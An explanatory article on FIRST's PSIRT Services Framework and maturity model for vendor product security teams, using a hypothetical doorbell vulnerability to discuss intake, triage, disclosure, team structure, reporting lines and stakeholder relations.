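# The FIRST PSIRT Services Framework and maturity models for vendor product security teams

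## What is a product security incident response team, and what is the FIRST framework?

A product security incident response team (PSIRT) is the group inside a company that handles security flaws in the products the company makes or sells. It receives reports of flaws, makes sure engineers check and fix them, and tells customers what to do. FIRST, the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, publishes the PSIRT Services Framework, which catalogues the services such a team can offer, and a companion document on how teams develop.

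Suppose a student sets up a new video doorbell and discovers that anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can set a new administrator password without entering the old one. A neighbour who knows the Wi-Fi code could watch through the camera. The student, who has no connection with the manufacturer, finds a security address on its website and reports the problem.

Someone at the company has to read the message, thank the student, and try the trick on a doorbell of the same model. If it works, engineers need to find out which other models run the same code, then write a fix and test it. The company also has to get the fix onto doorbells that are already installed and tell their owners about the flaw, preferably before burglars learn of it. Meanwhile, the student can publish what she knows at any time.

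FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Maturity Document* (2019) describes the same path in general terms, from the first report to the notice that customers receive. The company can deliver a complete fix, publish instructions that limit the risk, or decide not to deliver a fix.

### The parties and the terms

The student is a finder, meaning anyone who identifies a potential vulnerability. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020) counts researchers, security companies, ordinary users and governments as finders. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or an online service that someone can exploit. The definition of a finder includes the word "potential" because finders are sometimes wrong. The doorbell company is the vendor, meaning the person or organisation that developed the product or is responsible for maintaining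 it. FIRST's definition of a product includes systems that people give away, so volunteers who maintain a free program are vendors too.

Disclosure is harder if the faulty code came with a chip that other doorbell makers also buy, because a company that publishes early exposes the other makers' customers. A coordinator, which is a third party such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, can help finders and vendors handle and disclose the vulnerability. The parties may agree on an embargo, a hold on publishing the details until the affected vendors can release remedies. A remedy is any change that removes or mitigates the vulnerability, such as a software patch or a different setting. An advisory is the notice that describes the problem and what users should do.

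Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is an arrangement in which the finder tells the vendor first, and publication waits until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. Vendors usually set out their commitments in published policies. IBM, for instance, undertakes on its *Security vulnerability management* page not to confirm or disclose a vulnerability until it has finished its analysis and issued a fix or mitigation. The finder's cooperation is harder to secure, because nothing in the arrangement stops a finder from publishing alone. FIRST warns that PSIRTs which merely wait for researchers to contact them will have to work to "externally-controlled timeframes".

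When the doorbell company publishes, it will probably attach a CVE identifier. CVE is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a unique number, a description and at least one public reference, so that the vendor, its customers and the press know they are discussing the same flaw. Many organisations, including some vendors, now issue the numbers. FIRST noted in July 2026 that the programme had grown from 26 numbering authorities to more than 500.

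### How a PSIRT differs from a CSIRT

The doorbell maker may well already have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which protects an organisation's own systems and networks. The CSIRT would deal with a break-in to the company's payroll server, while the PSIRT handles the flaw in the doorbell. FIRST treats the PSIRT's focus on products as the key difference between the two teams.

A CSIRT mostly works on machines that its own organisation controls, and it can disconnect them in an emergency. A PSIRT handles flaws in products that are in other people's homes and offices. It needs product engineers to write the remedy and customers to install it, and it often learns of the flaw from a stranger. The PSIRT framework therefore gives a lot of space to relations with people outside the team. By contrast, FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework*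 (2019) begins its list of services with managing security events on an organisation's systems.

The responsibilities of a PSIRT and a CSIRT overlap when the product is an online service that the vendor runs itself, because a flaw there is both a product vulnerability and a hole in the vendor's own infrastructure. FIRST does not draw a sharp line between the two teams, and stresses that a PSIRT should not work in isolation from the rest of the organisation. It lists the repair of a hosted environment after a breach as one occasion for issuing an advisory. The CSIRT at a hospital or a bank also reads advisories from the vendors whose products the organisation uses, and FIRST advises PSIRTs to learn what formats and timelines those readers need.

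Usage of the team names has varied, and in 2022 FIRST volunteers started a project to standardise it. FIRST's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024) recognises four basic types: CSIRTs; PSIRTs; security operations centres, which watch systems for attacks; and information sharing and analysis centres, which circulate warnings among organisations with common interests.

### Where the framework came from

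FIRST is an association of such teams. SecurityBrief UK, in *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), reported that it had more than 820 member teams across over 110 countries. According to FIRST, work on services frameworks began in 2013 with CSIRTs in mind. While working on the CSIRT framework, its drafters realised that product teams offered quite different services in different settings, and FIRST decided to give them a separate document.

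Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* is dated summer 2018. The maturity document followed in 2019 and version 1.1 of the framework in spring 2020. Version 1.1 changed little, keeping the same six service areas and 28 services with some new wording. For example, the "Security Patch Release Management Plan" became the "Remedy Release Management Plan", a better title because many remedies are not patches. FIRST promised in version 1.0 to align the PSIRT and CSIRT documents, and version 1.1 still described this as future work.

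Version 1.1 appears to be current, since FIRST's news feed from late March to mid-November 2026 contains no announcement of a successor. In the same period, FIRST did release a set of metrics that covers all five service areas of the CSIRT framework.

The acknowledgements in version 1.1 list 18 people from 13 companies, including Siemens, Intel, Red Hat, Dell, Oracle, NVIDIA and SAP. No small firm or independent researcher is listed, although FIRST says it tries to include feedback from all sectors. The framework probably reflects what experienced people at large vendors believe works. It contains no data comparing teams that follow it with teams that do not.

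A special interest group of practitioners maintains the framework. A 2022 copy of FIRST's *PSIRT SIG* page lists continued development of the framework among the group's tasks and names Peter Allor of Red Hat and Josh Dembling of Intel as co-chairs. Both had contributed to version 1.1.

### How the framework is built

The framework has four levels. A service area groups related work. A service is a coherent set of actions towards a specific result. A function is an activity that helps fulfil a service's purpose, and a sub-function is part of a function.

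The student's search for an address shows how the levels fit together. Receiving her report belongs to the service area "Vulnerability Discovery". Within that area, the service "Intake of Vulnerability Reporting" contains the function "Ensure Reachability", which is meant to make it easy for anyone with something to report to find out how. One of its sub-functions is to reserve obvious e-mail names such as "psirt@" and "security@" on the company's domain. Each service and function has a description, a purpose and an intended outcome. These levels cover only what a team does. FIRST puts the details of how to do it in lists of tasks and actions in a separate document, which it can update more often.

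| Service area | What the work is for | Services |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stakeholder Ecosystem Management | Keeping everyone with a part in the response, inside and outside the company, informed and involved | 1.1 Internal stakeholder management; 1.2 Finder community engagement; 1.3 Community and organizational engagement; 1.4 Downstream stakeholder management; 1.5 Incident communications coordination within the organization; 1.6 Reward finders with recognition and acknowledgement; 1.7 Stakeholder metrics |
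| 2. Vulnerability Discovery | Learning of possible flaws, from reports or by looking for them | 2.1 Intake of vulnerability reporting; 2.2 Identify unreported vulnerabilities; 2.3 Monitoring for product component vulnerabilities; 2.4 Identifying new vulnerabilities; 2.5 Vulnerability discovery metrics |
| 3. Vulnerability Triage and Analysis | Deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is | 3.1 Vulnerability qualification; 3.2 Established finders; 3.3 Vulnerability reproduction |
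| 4. Remediation | Preparing, testing and releasing a remedy, in a hurry if necessary | 4.1 Remedy release management plan; 4.2 Remediation; 4.3 Incident handling; 4.4 Vulnerability release metrics |
| 5. Vulnerability Disclosure | Agreeing with other parties when and how to publish, and telling users | 5.1 Notification; 5.2 Coordination; 5.3 Disclosure; 5.4 Vulnerability metrics |
| 6. Training and Education | Teaching the team and the rest of the company their parts in the process | 6.1 Training the PSIRT; 6.2 Training the development team; 6.3 Training the validation team; 6.4 Continuing education for all stakeholders; 6.5 Provide feedback mechanisms |

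Areas 2 to 5 cover the stages of handling a single vulnerability report, in order. Areas 1 and 6 run continuously. A separate chapter on "operational foundations" covers what a company needs before this work can start, such as a budget and executive support. An introductory part describes three ways of organising the team.

The number of services a team offers would be a poor measure of how much it does, because the 28 services differ in size and some overlap. Four of them concern metrics, and their contents overlap. For example, the reports on discovery and remedies both count confirmed vulnerabilities by third-party component and by type of weakness. Services 6.2 and 6.3 involve less training than their names suggest. The PSIRT explains its own process to developers and testers and encourages the company to train them properly, but FIRST places secure-development training and the training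 of testers outside the PSIRT's job.

FIRST also sees the team's role as more than fixing finished products. Most product vulnerabilities are found after release, and FIRST calls them "quality escapes", faults that should have been caught earlier. A PSIRT that sees the same mistake across products can feed that knowledge back into the secure development lifecycle, the company's process for building security into products from the design stage onwards.

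### The two ISO standards

Two international standards cover some of the same work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers vulnerability disclosure, which is how the vendor deals with the outside world, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers vulnerability handling, which is the work inside the company. In the doorbell case, ISO/IEC 29147 applies to the address the student writes to and the advisory that owners eventually read, and ISO/IEC 30111 applies to the checking and repair in between.

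Version 1.1 of the FIRST framework takes its definitions of finder, product, advisory and remediation from ISO/IEC 29147, and those of vendor, coordinator and vulnerability from ISO/IEC 30111. In the maturity document, FIRST recommends that new teams writing their first policies use ISO/IEC 30111 for managing vulnerabilities and ISO/IEC 29147 for handling information. The framework adds guidance on the team's funding, staff, training and working relations across the company.

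The Daily Swig's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* explained that ISO standards are usually written for vendors and concentrate on disclosure between two parties. For cases with many vendors, FIRST has separate guidelines on multi-party disclosure, and the PSIRT framework refers its readers to them. Serge Droz, then FIRST's chair, told The Daily Swig that these guidelines were consistent with the ISO standard but gave more detail and more practical advice.

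Version 1.1 of the framework cites the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 and the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 30111, although ISO had revised both by 2020. CERT has pointed vendors setting up a PSIRT to the same editions. A team that starts from either source should look for the later editions.

### What status the framework has

FIRST lists the services frameworks among its standards, but compliance with the PSIRT framework is voluntary, and there is no certification or audit. In the opening notice, FIRST describes the contents as what it believes are best practices, offered "for informational purposes only". Teams can choose their own model, and the maturity document groups the services a team "might select" at a given point into three levels, from basic to advanced. FIRST (2019) is more explicit about the sister framework, saying that it expects no CSIRT to provide every service on the list.

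Voluntary catalogues like this can still be influential because they give people a shared set of names. TF-CSIRT's *De facto standards* page, written for European response teams, includes the CSIRT framework for roughly this reason, as common names for services make a team easier for others to understand. FIRST intended the frameworks as a basis for training courses and later observed that new teams were using them to draw up their first list of services.

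The PSIRT framework seems to have spread in the same way. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre, and the industry group Software ISAC translated version 1.0 of FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework* into Japanese, and the PSIRTs of Panasonic and Sony reviewed the translation. Intel's *Industry engagement* page describes the framework as partly the work of its own employees. IBM describes its process as "influenced by the FIRST framework" and names four stages (discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure) that match the framework's service areas 2 to 5. It handles reports of AI vulnerabilities through the same process as other security reports. Because there is no certification for the framework, outsiders have no simple way to check how closely any vendor follows it.

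## Where does the team sit in the company, and who staffs it?

A PSIRT depends on people it doesn't manage. At the doorbell company, the engineers who can fix the password flaw belong to a product team with its own manager, budget and launch dates. How quickly they do so depends partly on what the PSIRT has the right to ask of them and on who backs the PSIRT if they refuse.

### What a company needs before the first report

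FIRST lists ten preparations, which it calls "operational foundations". The five strategic ones are an executive sponsor, a list of stakeholders, a charter, an organisational model, and support from managers across the company. The three tactical ones are budget, staff and tools. The two operational ones are written policies and procedures, and a way of evaluating the team. FIRST describes the result each should achieve, but mostly doesn't explain what goes wrong without it.

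A PSIRT first needs an executive sponsor. FIRST warns new teams that they will have to ask colleagues to put security work ahead of their own, and calls a written mandate for this "critical". Suppose the doorbell engineers are two weeks from launching a new model when the PSIRT asks them to stop and repair the old one. Without a written mandate, their manager can agree that the flaw is serious but still say that it must wait until after the launch, and nobody in the room has the authority to overrule that decision. Meanwhile the student, who agreed to keep quiet for a limited time, may decide that the company is stalling and publish. A vice-president's spoken promise of support is better than nothing, but it is hard to prove at a meeting the vice-president does not attend.

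The team can get its mandate from a charter and a few policies. According to FIRST, most charters state the team's mission, its stakeholders, the organisation that sponsors it and its scope (how far its responsibility and influence reach across the company). FIRST's charter template has a blank for the executive who sponsors and funds the team. Under its policy template, staff must submit all known vulnerabilities to the PSIRT, and triage must finish within a set number of days. The company also promises remedies according to the flaw's impact and "as defined by PSIRT".

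The promise of remedies would help in the argument over the launch, because it gives the PSIRT a say in what the company owes its customers. But it doesn't give the engineers a deadline. The company needs an agreed repair time for that, and FIRST includes a "Remediation Service Level Agreement" among the policies a new team could establish.

FIRST is inconsistent about when a team needs a written mandate and a clear charter. The main text emphasises both for new teams. The checklist at the back of the same document tells new teams to secure a sponsor, identify stakeholders, and establish a budget and policies, but leaves the charter, the organisational model and management support to the second of three levels. A company that follows only the checklist could end up with policies that the PSIRT has no clear authority to enforce. The advice in the main text seems better, since a one-page charter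 takes little time to write and the first vulnerability report may lead to a dispute with a product team.

Gaps in the other foundations tend to show up during a case. A team that has never listed its stakeholders may discover in an emergency that it knows nobody at the chip supplier or in customer support. If the sponsor is enthusiastic but the managers below are not, the PSIRT gets no engineers. The budget should cover salaries, equipment, software licences, training and travel. Without a budget, the company will probably keep leaving vulnerability reports to people who have other jobs. FIRST counts dedicated staff among the few essentials for a company that cannot do everything at once.

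The tools include a reporting channel, encrypted communication and a database for tracking cases. Without a database, a report may sit in the inbox of someone who is on holiday. FIRST acknowledges that missing procedures can make responses inconsistent, but it expects new teams to have few procedures and suggests that they write down how they handle their early cases. A team that never evaluates its own work will struggle to show executives why it needs another analyst.

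### Three ways of dividing the work

Most companies, according to FIRST, use one of three models: distributed, centralised or hybrid. The student's report would take a different route through each.

In a distributed model, a small core PSIRT logs the report and notifies the doorbell's product manager and security engineer. The product team tests the reported attack and writes the patch. The PSIRT helps plan the remedy and drafts the advisory. It also writes the rules everyone follows and maintains the network of representatives in the product teams.

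In a centralised model, a larger PSIRT does most of the work itself. FIRST outlines a team with three departments. One manages the programme and its ticketing system, another monitors and assesses vulnerabilities, and a remediation department supplies code fixes to the product engineers. A hybrid model combines features of the centralised and distributed models.

| | Distributed | Centralised | Hybrid |
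|---|---|---|---|
| Core team | Small | Large, with staff from several departments | Varies |
| Who triages | Representatives in the product teams | The PSIRT's own analysts | Either, by agreement |
| Who writes the fix | Product engineers | The PSIRT, which passes code to product engineers | Either, by agreement |
| Who reports to whom | Representatives do not report to the PSIRT | PSIRT staff report to one or more executives responsible for product security | Depends on the mix |
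| Suits | Large companies with many different products | Smaller companies, or those with similar products | Companies that fit neither description |
| Strengths | Shares cost and workload; grows with the product range | Concentrates expertise; gives the PSIRT more control and accountability | Adapts to the company's structure |
| Weakness | Little control over the people who do the work | Expensive specialists; hard to expand as the range grows | Possible confusion over who owns a case |

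In the distributed model, the PSIRT does not control the people it relies on. FIRST warns in its annex on the models' pros and cons that product areas may put their own interests ahead of the PSIRT's work. It also lists spreading costs across the company as an advantage, but product managers who pay part of the cost have a reason to keep it small.

A centralised PSIRT controls its own budget, policies and resources, but FIRST lists as a drawback that important decisions still need the cooperation or approval of other department heads. At the doorbell company, a patch from the PSIRT's own programmers would still have to go through the product team's build and release process, so a centralised PSIRT needs the written mandate too. It also needs people who know every product well enough to fix it, which is feasible for a range of similar doorbells but much harder for a company that also sells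 pumps and hospital monitors.

FIRST says least about the hybrid model. It tells companies to consider their structure, size, product range and development methods, but proposes no standard division of labour. If the doorbell company bought a maker of smart locks, it might keep the central PSIRT fixing doorbells while the lock engineers fixed locks. A flaw in the phone app that controls both could then go unfixed because each group assumed the other was handling it. FIRST stresses that a team must know who does what with an incoming report, and a company using the hybrid model has to write down those responsibilities for each product.

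Parts of the framework seem to assume that teams outside the PSIRT write the fixes. In the chapter on training, for example, FIRST wants PSIRT staff to learn enough to do initial triage before handing a case to the teams that develop, test and release remedies. This assumption fits a distributed or hybrid team better than a centralised one.

### Who should the PSIRT report to?

FIRST says the PSIRT needs enough autonomy to take an independent and objective view of the company's vulnerabilities, and should report to an executive who confirms its authority. FIRST does not specify which executive, and accepts that the reporting line may change as the team matures or after a severe vulnerability.

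The two requirements are hard to meet together because an executive with power over the product teams usually has a stake in their schedules.

A PSIRT that reports to the head of engineering is close to the people who write fixes, and its boss can order them to start work on one. But the same boss is responsible for release dates. If fixing an old product delays a new one, the executive who should defend the PSIRT's severity rating also gains the most from a lower one.

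A chief security officer has no product launch to protect, which makes it easier to rate flaws honestly. But the officer may have no authority over developers, in which case the PSIRT has to rely on favours from them. The officer also has to divide attention between product flaws and attacks on the company's own network. The officer is less independent if the flaw is in an online service that the security department was supposed to protect, because publishing the flaw exposes the department's own failure.

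A PSIRT under the legal department could publish advisories later, and with less detail, than customers need. A lawyer's job is to limit the company's legal exposure, and a frank advisory might become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers can make a product team listen, though, and FIRST expects the PSIRT to involve them wherever it sits, since some reports raise questions of liability.

A quality department may suit a PSIRT better, because its staff are used to holding back products that fail a test. But FIRST regards most product vulnerabilities as "quality escapes", so each confirmed report also counts against the department that let the product through.

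Evidence on which placement works best is scarce. The closest figures cover software security groups, which help a company build secure software and may or may not include the PSIRT. They come from an early round of the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of corporate software security programmes. Among the 30 programmes in that round, InformIT reported seven groups under the chief information officer, seven under the chief technology officer and six under the chief security officer. Three were under the general counsel or a compliance and risk office, and two reported directly to the founder or chief executive. No single placement was standard, and the figures don't measure how quickly each group got flaws fixed.

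Whichever reporting line a company chooses, it could give the PSIRT a second way to escalate disputes. For instance, if the head of engineering rejects a severity rating, the PSIRT might take the case to the chief security officer under a rule that both executives had already signed.

### What vendors publish about their teams

Cisco's PSIRT dates to 1995, according to TF-CSIRT's *Cisco PSIRT* entry. Cisco (2024) describes it as a global team of incident managers, risk managers and content managers who provide support around the clock. The team coordinates product fixes and is the only group at Cisco with authority to disclose vulnerability information to customers. This gives the PSIRT some leverage, since a product team that wants to play down a flaw cannot publish its own version.

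The arrangement is looser for online services. Under Cisco's *Security Vulnerability Policy*, the teams that operate a cloud service make sure flaws get fixed and patches reach every customer's copy. They also usually tell customers about security events in the service. This is slightly inconsistent with the PSIRT's exclusive right to disclose, unless Cisco distinguishes "security events" from vulnerabilities.

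Other large vendors describe their PSIRTs mainly as coordinators. In 2019, FIRST reproduced mission statements from Microsoft, IBM, Brocade, Dell, Red Hat and Honeywell. The first four all use some form of the word "coordinate", and none of the six vendors plainly says that its PSIRT writes the patches. Microsoft calls its Security Response Center the liaison between outside researchers and product teams. Honeywell makes its PSIRT's services part of the secure development lifecycle. Red Hat lists keeping its own security staff happy as one of its aims.

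*The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar pattern at three vendors. Siemens ProductCERT investigates reports and publishes advisories, Microsoft's centre handles reports and coordinates disclosure, and Red Hat's team coordinates the response across its products. CERT/CC likewise describes the typical PSIRT as both the contact for outsiders and the coordinator between internal departments. These accounts fit the distributed and hybrid models better than the centralised one, as one would expect of vendors with many products.

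However, mission statements are a poor guide to a team's independence. None of the six from 2019 names the executive the team reports to, so a finder or customer cannot tell from them whether the person who rates a flaw works for the person who has to pay for the fix.

### What ENISA's survey found

Biro, Marion and Rettel (2021) questioned PSIRTs directly for *PSIRT Expertise and Capabilities Development*, a study for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They set out to study PSIRTs in health and energy but found so few that they included other sectors. Their desk research counted 62 PSIRT sources inside and outside the EU. Digital companies accounted for 41 of these, health for three and energy for two.

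They then identified 22 PSIRTs and 39 national or sectoral CSIRTs for a questionnaire. Seven PSIRTs and 22 CSIRTs from 19 EU countries answered, and two of the PSIRTs also gave interviews. With only seven PSIRTs, one different answer moves a result by 14 percentage points. Teams that answer surveys are probably better organised than teams that ignore them. The study is therefore more useful for the problems it uncovered than for its percentages.

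Poor visibility was one of the main problems. Biro and colleagues found that some companies never mention their PSIRT in company documents. A national CSIRT reported that it was sometimes unclear whether to contact the support team, the product team or the PSIRT. At one company, the chief information security officer did not know that a PSIRT had existed there for some years.

Biro and colleagues link this low internal profile to the lack of a clear sponsor. The PSIRTs could report to a chief technology officer, a chief information security officer, a product security officer, the manager of the CSIRT or another business function. A PSIRT's authority depends partly on its visibility, because an engineer who has never heard of the team is unlikely to set aside work on a launch for it.

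The teams' work outside incident response varied. Two teams took no part in their company's software development process. One said the products were too diverse for its members to know in enough detail, so it relied on a product security officer in each product team. This arrangement resembles FIRST's distributed model, for which FIRST gives the same reason. The other team belonged to a larger security centre that did take part. The remaining teams were commonly involved in testing and release, but less often in the earlier stages, when design changes are usually cheaper.

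Most of the responding teams were more than five years old. They had started without much outside guidance, and each company had worked out its own scope and procedures. Companies with a PSIRT almost always had a CSIRT too, mostly with separate members and budgets. Most PSIRTs measured their efficiency by counting the vulnerabilities reported and fixed. Biro and colleagues point out that a PSIRT does not control how many flaws people find, so a year with few reports may not be evidence of how well it works.

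The PSIRTs wanted people who understood both application security and the business. One respondent said members need technical skill to judge whether a report could be real and whether the business side's response makes sense. Biro and colleagues recommend mixing software developers trained in security with security specialists who have learned software development. A security specialist with no development background might propose strong encryption for a device, such as a cheap doorbell, whose processor may be too weak to run it.

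### How large are the teams?

Figures for the size of PSIRTs are hard to find, and those for neighbouring teams give only a rough idea. InformIT reported that the median software security group had 13 people in an early BSIMM round covering 26 companies. On average, the groups were 1.13% of the number of developers, or about one person for every 90. But the median company had 3,000 developers, and 13 people would be less than 0.5% of that. Smaller companies probably raise the average, so a large vendor that used it to plan a team might expect too many people.

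Staffing had changed little by 2019. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gives an average group of 13.1 people, or one for every 73 developers, and an average "satellite" of 110. The satellite is BSIMM's name for interested developers, testers and others outside the central group who help with security. These people resemble the product-team representatives in FIRST's distributed model. According to Black Duck, 13 of the 15 highest-scoring companies in the following round had a satellite, with an average of 269 people. High scores and large satellites may both reflect large security budgets.

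IANS Research's *The Evolution of Security Organization Design* (2025), based on surveys of 1,500 security chiefs and other security professionals, reports that entire security departments have 15 to 49 full-time staff at companies with annual revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion. Fortune 500-sized companies, with revenue above $7 billion, have 50 or more. These departments also handle work such as network monitoring and staff logins, so the figures are at best a rough upper limit on how many people a company might assign to product flaws.

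Even a good survey of PSIRT headcounts would be hard to interpret, because a distributed team of five may draw on 60 engineers in product groups, while a centralised team of 20 may do all the work alone. Comparing the two would require counting the hours that everyone in the company spends on product vulnerabilities, relative to the number and difficulty of the reports.

### Who receives training?

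Because so much of the work happens outside the PSIRT, FIRST extends its training service area to most of the company. PSIRT staff themselves need four kinds of training:

- Technical training covers common attacks, cryptography, access control and the company's own products, along with rules for particular industries, such as health privacy law.
- Communications training prepares staff to correspond with finders without creating legal or regulatory trouble.
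- Process training covers how the team tracks a report, who has which role and when to update the finder.
- Tools training includes the bug tracker, where only people who need to know should see security flaws, and the tools that track third-party components.

FIRST regards professional certifications as a base that staff must keep updating through conferences, industry groups and reading.

Developers need to learn why the PSIRT process exists and what information to record for it. Development teams often move on to another project after a launch, so when the student reports a flaw in a four-year-old doorbell, the PSIRT has to find someone who remembers how the password screen works. FIRST therefore wants each team to record the names of its security architect, lead developer and lead tester. The record should also list third-party components, the update process, what the product logs, and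 any security exceptions the company allowed. Testers learn which versions the company still supports and how to check that a fix or workaround has not broken something else.

Other departments need narrower training. Executives learn when they must approve an advisory, and lawyers learn the deadlines. Government affairs staff may need to deal with regulators. Marketing and sales staff learn what they can claim about security. The press office should have a contact ready before a journalist calls.

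Support staff may matter most, since a customer who finds a flaw will often call the help line. Even Cisco's PSIRT phone numbers lead to general customer support, and Cisco asks callers to say they have a product security issue or quote a reference code. An untrained agent at the doorbell company could easily mistake the student's report for a password problem.

FIRST devotes only a few lines in this service area to passing lessons back to developers. It says the company should use its analysis of a flaw's root cause to teach the people involved and prevent similar flaws. It describes how to do this under stakeholder management. After a case, the PSIRT holds a postmortem meeting with the internal groups that worked on the remedy and the announcements. They record what went well, what could have gone better and what they will change. If the doorbell flaw came from a missing check, the people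 who run the secure development lifecycle can add that check to design reviews, but someone must have the authority to make the product teams adopt it.

The order of training can also cause trouble. FIRST's checklist puts training for the PSIRT at the second level, and training for developers and continuing education for everyone else at the third. A young PSIRT that follows it will ask engineers for urgent work before anyone has explained its process to them. An hour's briefing for each product team would remedy this, and the company could give it before a full curriculum is ready.

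TechIntelPro's report on the sixteenth BSIMM study describes a recent move towards short lessons given when people need them, with 29% more organisations delivering security expertise through open collaboration channels. For a PSIRT, a natural time to give such a lesson is while an engineer is trying to fix the faulty code.

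## How do reports reach the team, and whom must it work with?

The student who found the doorbell flaw made the PSIRT's job easier by looking for the right address and writing to it. Other finders write to customer support, post on social media or tell nobody. FIRST's service area on vulnerability discovery covers how a team can learn of all these flaws, and its service area on stakeholders covers the people the team must then work with.

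### From the first message to an open case

Intake begins with a published contact. FIRST wants contact details in product manuals, on the company's website, in search results, on the main lists of response teams and with the bodies that issue CVE numbers. This partly protects the company, since a finder can't then claim that nobody was available to take the report. Manion (2018), in *Vulnerability Standards Update*, also points PSIRTs to security.txt, a small file that gives the security contact and sits in a standard place on a website. A missing contact can be a legal problem too. Manion quotes a US Federal Trade Commission action that faulted a company for having no adequate process for receiving outsiders' reports.

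The channel should be private, because a report may contain working instructions for an attack or details of the network where the finder noticed the flaw. FIRST suggests encrypted e-mail or a web form with an encrypted connection. It recommends in its maturity document that even a new team publish a key for PGP, a common e-mail encryption system. The student may never have used PGP, so a form would probably suit her better, and the company can use the form to ask for the details it needs. Some people will use neither, and FIRST advises the team to check general company inboxes and social media accounts as well.

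PSIRT staff routinely open files from strangers, which makes them an easy target for attackers who disguise malware as a vulnerability report. FIRST therefore advises teams to process reports in isolation from the company's working systems.

The team then quickly acknowledges the report and thanks the student. This shows her that somebody has taken it seriously, even though checking the password flaw might take a week. FIRST recommends an internal agreement on response times. Some companies will also need staff on call, or offices in different time zones that hand work to each other, so that a critical report doesn't wait until Monday.

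The report also needs a case number, so that the PSIRT, the engineers and the finder can refer to the same record. A team that gets few reports may open a case for each one as it arrives, while a team that gets many may first check whether a report is valid. Checking first keeps invalid reports out of the case system, but a report without a number is easier to lose. A busy team could reduce that risk by putting a temporary reference in its acknowledgement.

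FIRST suggests that a usable report include at least four things: a written description, the steps to reproduce the problem, the platforms the finder tested, and a proof of concept (code or a demonstration showing that the attack works). The student could give the doorbell's model and software version, list the screens she opened, and attach a video of herself changing the password. Publishing this list in advance saves the company and the finder several rounds of questions. But the company shouldn't reject a report just because it falls short, since a customer who can't write a proof of concept may still have found a serious flaw. FIRST tells teams to expect reports of varying quality.

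### Flaws that nobody sends to the vendor

Some finders publish without contacting the vendor, and others try to make contact and fail. FIRST suggests that PSIRTs watch databases of exploits (working attack code), conference programmes, the writings of established finders, and the news. If a conference lists a talk on hijacking video doorbells, the PSIRT can write to the speaker beforehand to ask whether the company's products have the flaw, and whether the speaker tried to report it and got no answer.

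FIRST's stated purpose for watching the news after a serious accident at a customer's site is "refuting" that a product vulnerability contributed. This is slightly odd, because the PSIRT will sometimes find that one did. It would do better to investigate before anyone at the company issues a denial.

Third-party components are a larger source of work. A doorbell may contain a chip maker's software, a free library that runs its settings page, and video code from another division of the same company. People who buy the doorbell will expect the doorbell company to deal with a flaw in any of them, although the company has only indirect control over the repair.

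The PSIRT needs a list of the components and versions in each product, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM). Suppose the maintainers of the free library announce a flaw in all versions before 2.4. With an SBOM, an analyst can search for the library and learn within minutes that two doorbells and a camera contain version 2.3. Without one, the analyst has to ask every product team, and the engineers who built the camera may have left. Manion lists two standard formats for recording this kind of information, SPDX and SWID tags. An SBOM does not show whether an attacker can exploit the flaw in a particular product. The doorbell, for example, may never use the faulty part of the library.

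The list is only useful if the team also hears about new flaws. FIRST recommends subscribing to suppliers' advisories and to the security mailing lists of open-source projects. For components whose suppliers publish no advisories or have gone out of business, the team can use public databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database, or pay for a commercial service. The team needs a separate channel to other divisions of the company, since they rarely publish advisories about components they supply internally.

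FIRST suggests sending most component notices automatically to the developers concerned, who can often follow the supplier's instructions and include the fix in the next release. The PSIRT steps in when a case is more urgent, or when customers must do something to get the fixed version. However, FIRST doesn't expect a team to have a full component list until the second of its three maturity levels, so a new PSIRT without one may first hear of a flaw in a component from a customer.

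### The people around the PSIRT

Before a case arises, FIRST recommends drawing up a grid of stakeholders against products and versions, and learning how each group likes to receive information. The main exchanges look like this:

| Group | What the PSIRT needs from them | What they need from the PSIRT |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Authority, and notice of changes in company policy | Facts about risk that they can use in business decisions |
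| Legal and communications | Advice on regulation, and approved ways to address the public | Warning before a case becomes public |
| Engineering and product managers | People who know the code, and time for the repair | Clear reports, priorities and data on recurring mistakes |
| Support and sales | Problems that customers mention to them | Explanations they can pass on when a flaw becomes public |
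| Finders | Early, private and detailed reports | Prompt replies, confidentiality and credit |
| Other vendors' PSIRTs | Technical help and word of shared flaws | The same in return, and respect for embargoes |
| Coordinators and government CSIRTs | Early reports and introductions | Reliable handling of confidential information |
| Upstream suppliers | Fixes for their components | Reports of flaws, and sometimes engineering help |
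| Downstream customers and resellers | Their own reports, and a way to reach them | Clear guidance, and ways to limit the risk until a remedy arrives |

Some of these interests conflict. If the chip maker tells the doorbell company about a flaw under embargo, the company has to keep quiet. FIRST says a PSIRT should honour the terms that a finder or reporting organisation sets, but also that customers should receive quick and clear guidance. During the embargo, the company may know that its customers' doorbells are vulnerable and be unable to tell them. It can at least use the time to prepare instructions for the day of publication.

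FIRST says that contracts and confidentiality agreements should ideally cover relations with suppliers and resellers. Such agreements work with a chip maker but seldom with the volunteers who maintain a free software library, who may have no obligation to the company. FIRST recommends that the PSIRT take part in these projects and contribute expertise, so that it knows whom to call in an emergency and the volunteers have some reason to respond.

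Security companies belong on the grid too. They investigate break-ins for their own customers and may have evidence of an attack that the PSIRT would never see. Some also act as brokers, buying information about flaws from finders and passing it to vendors with a deadline for fixing them. FIRST advises vendors that often hear from brokers to deal with them directly and agree on workable deadlines.

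### What finders want

FIRST distinguishes academics who want to publish, professionals who work for money or for an employer, and hobbyists who may want the respect of their peers. These motives affect how a PSIRT should treat a report. An academic may have a conference date that can't move, whereas a hobbyist may be happy to wait if the company keeps in touch.

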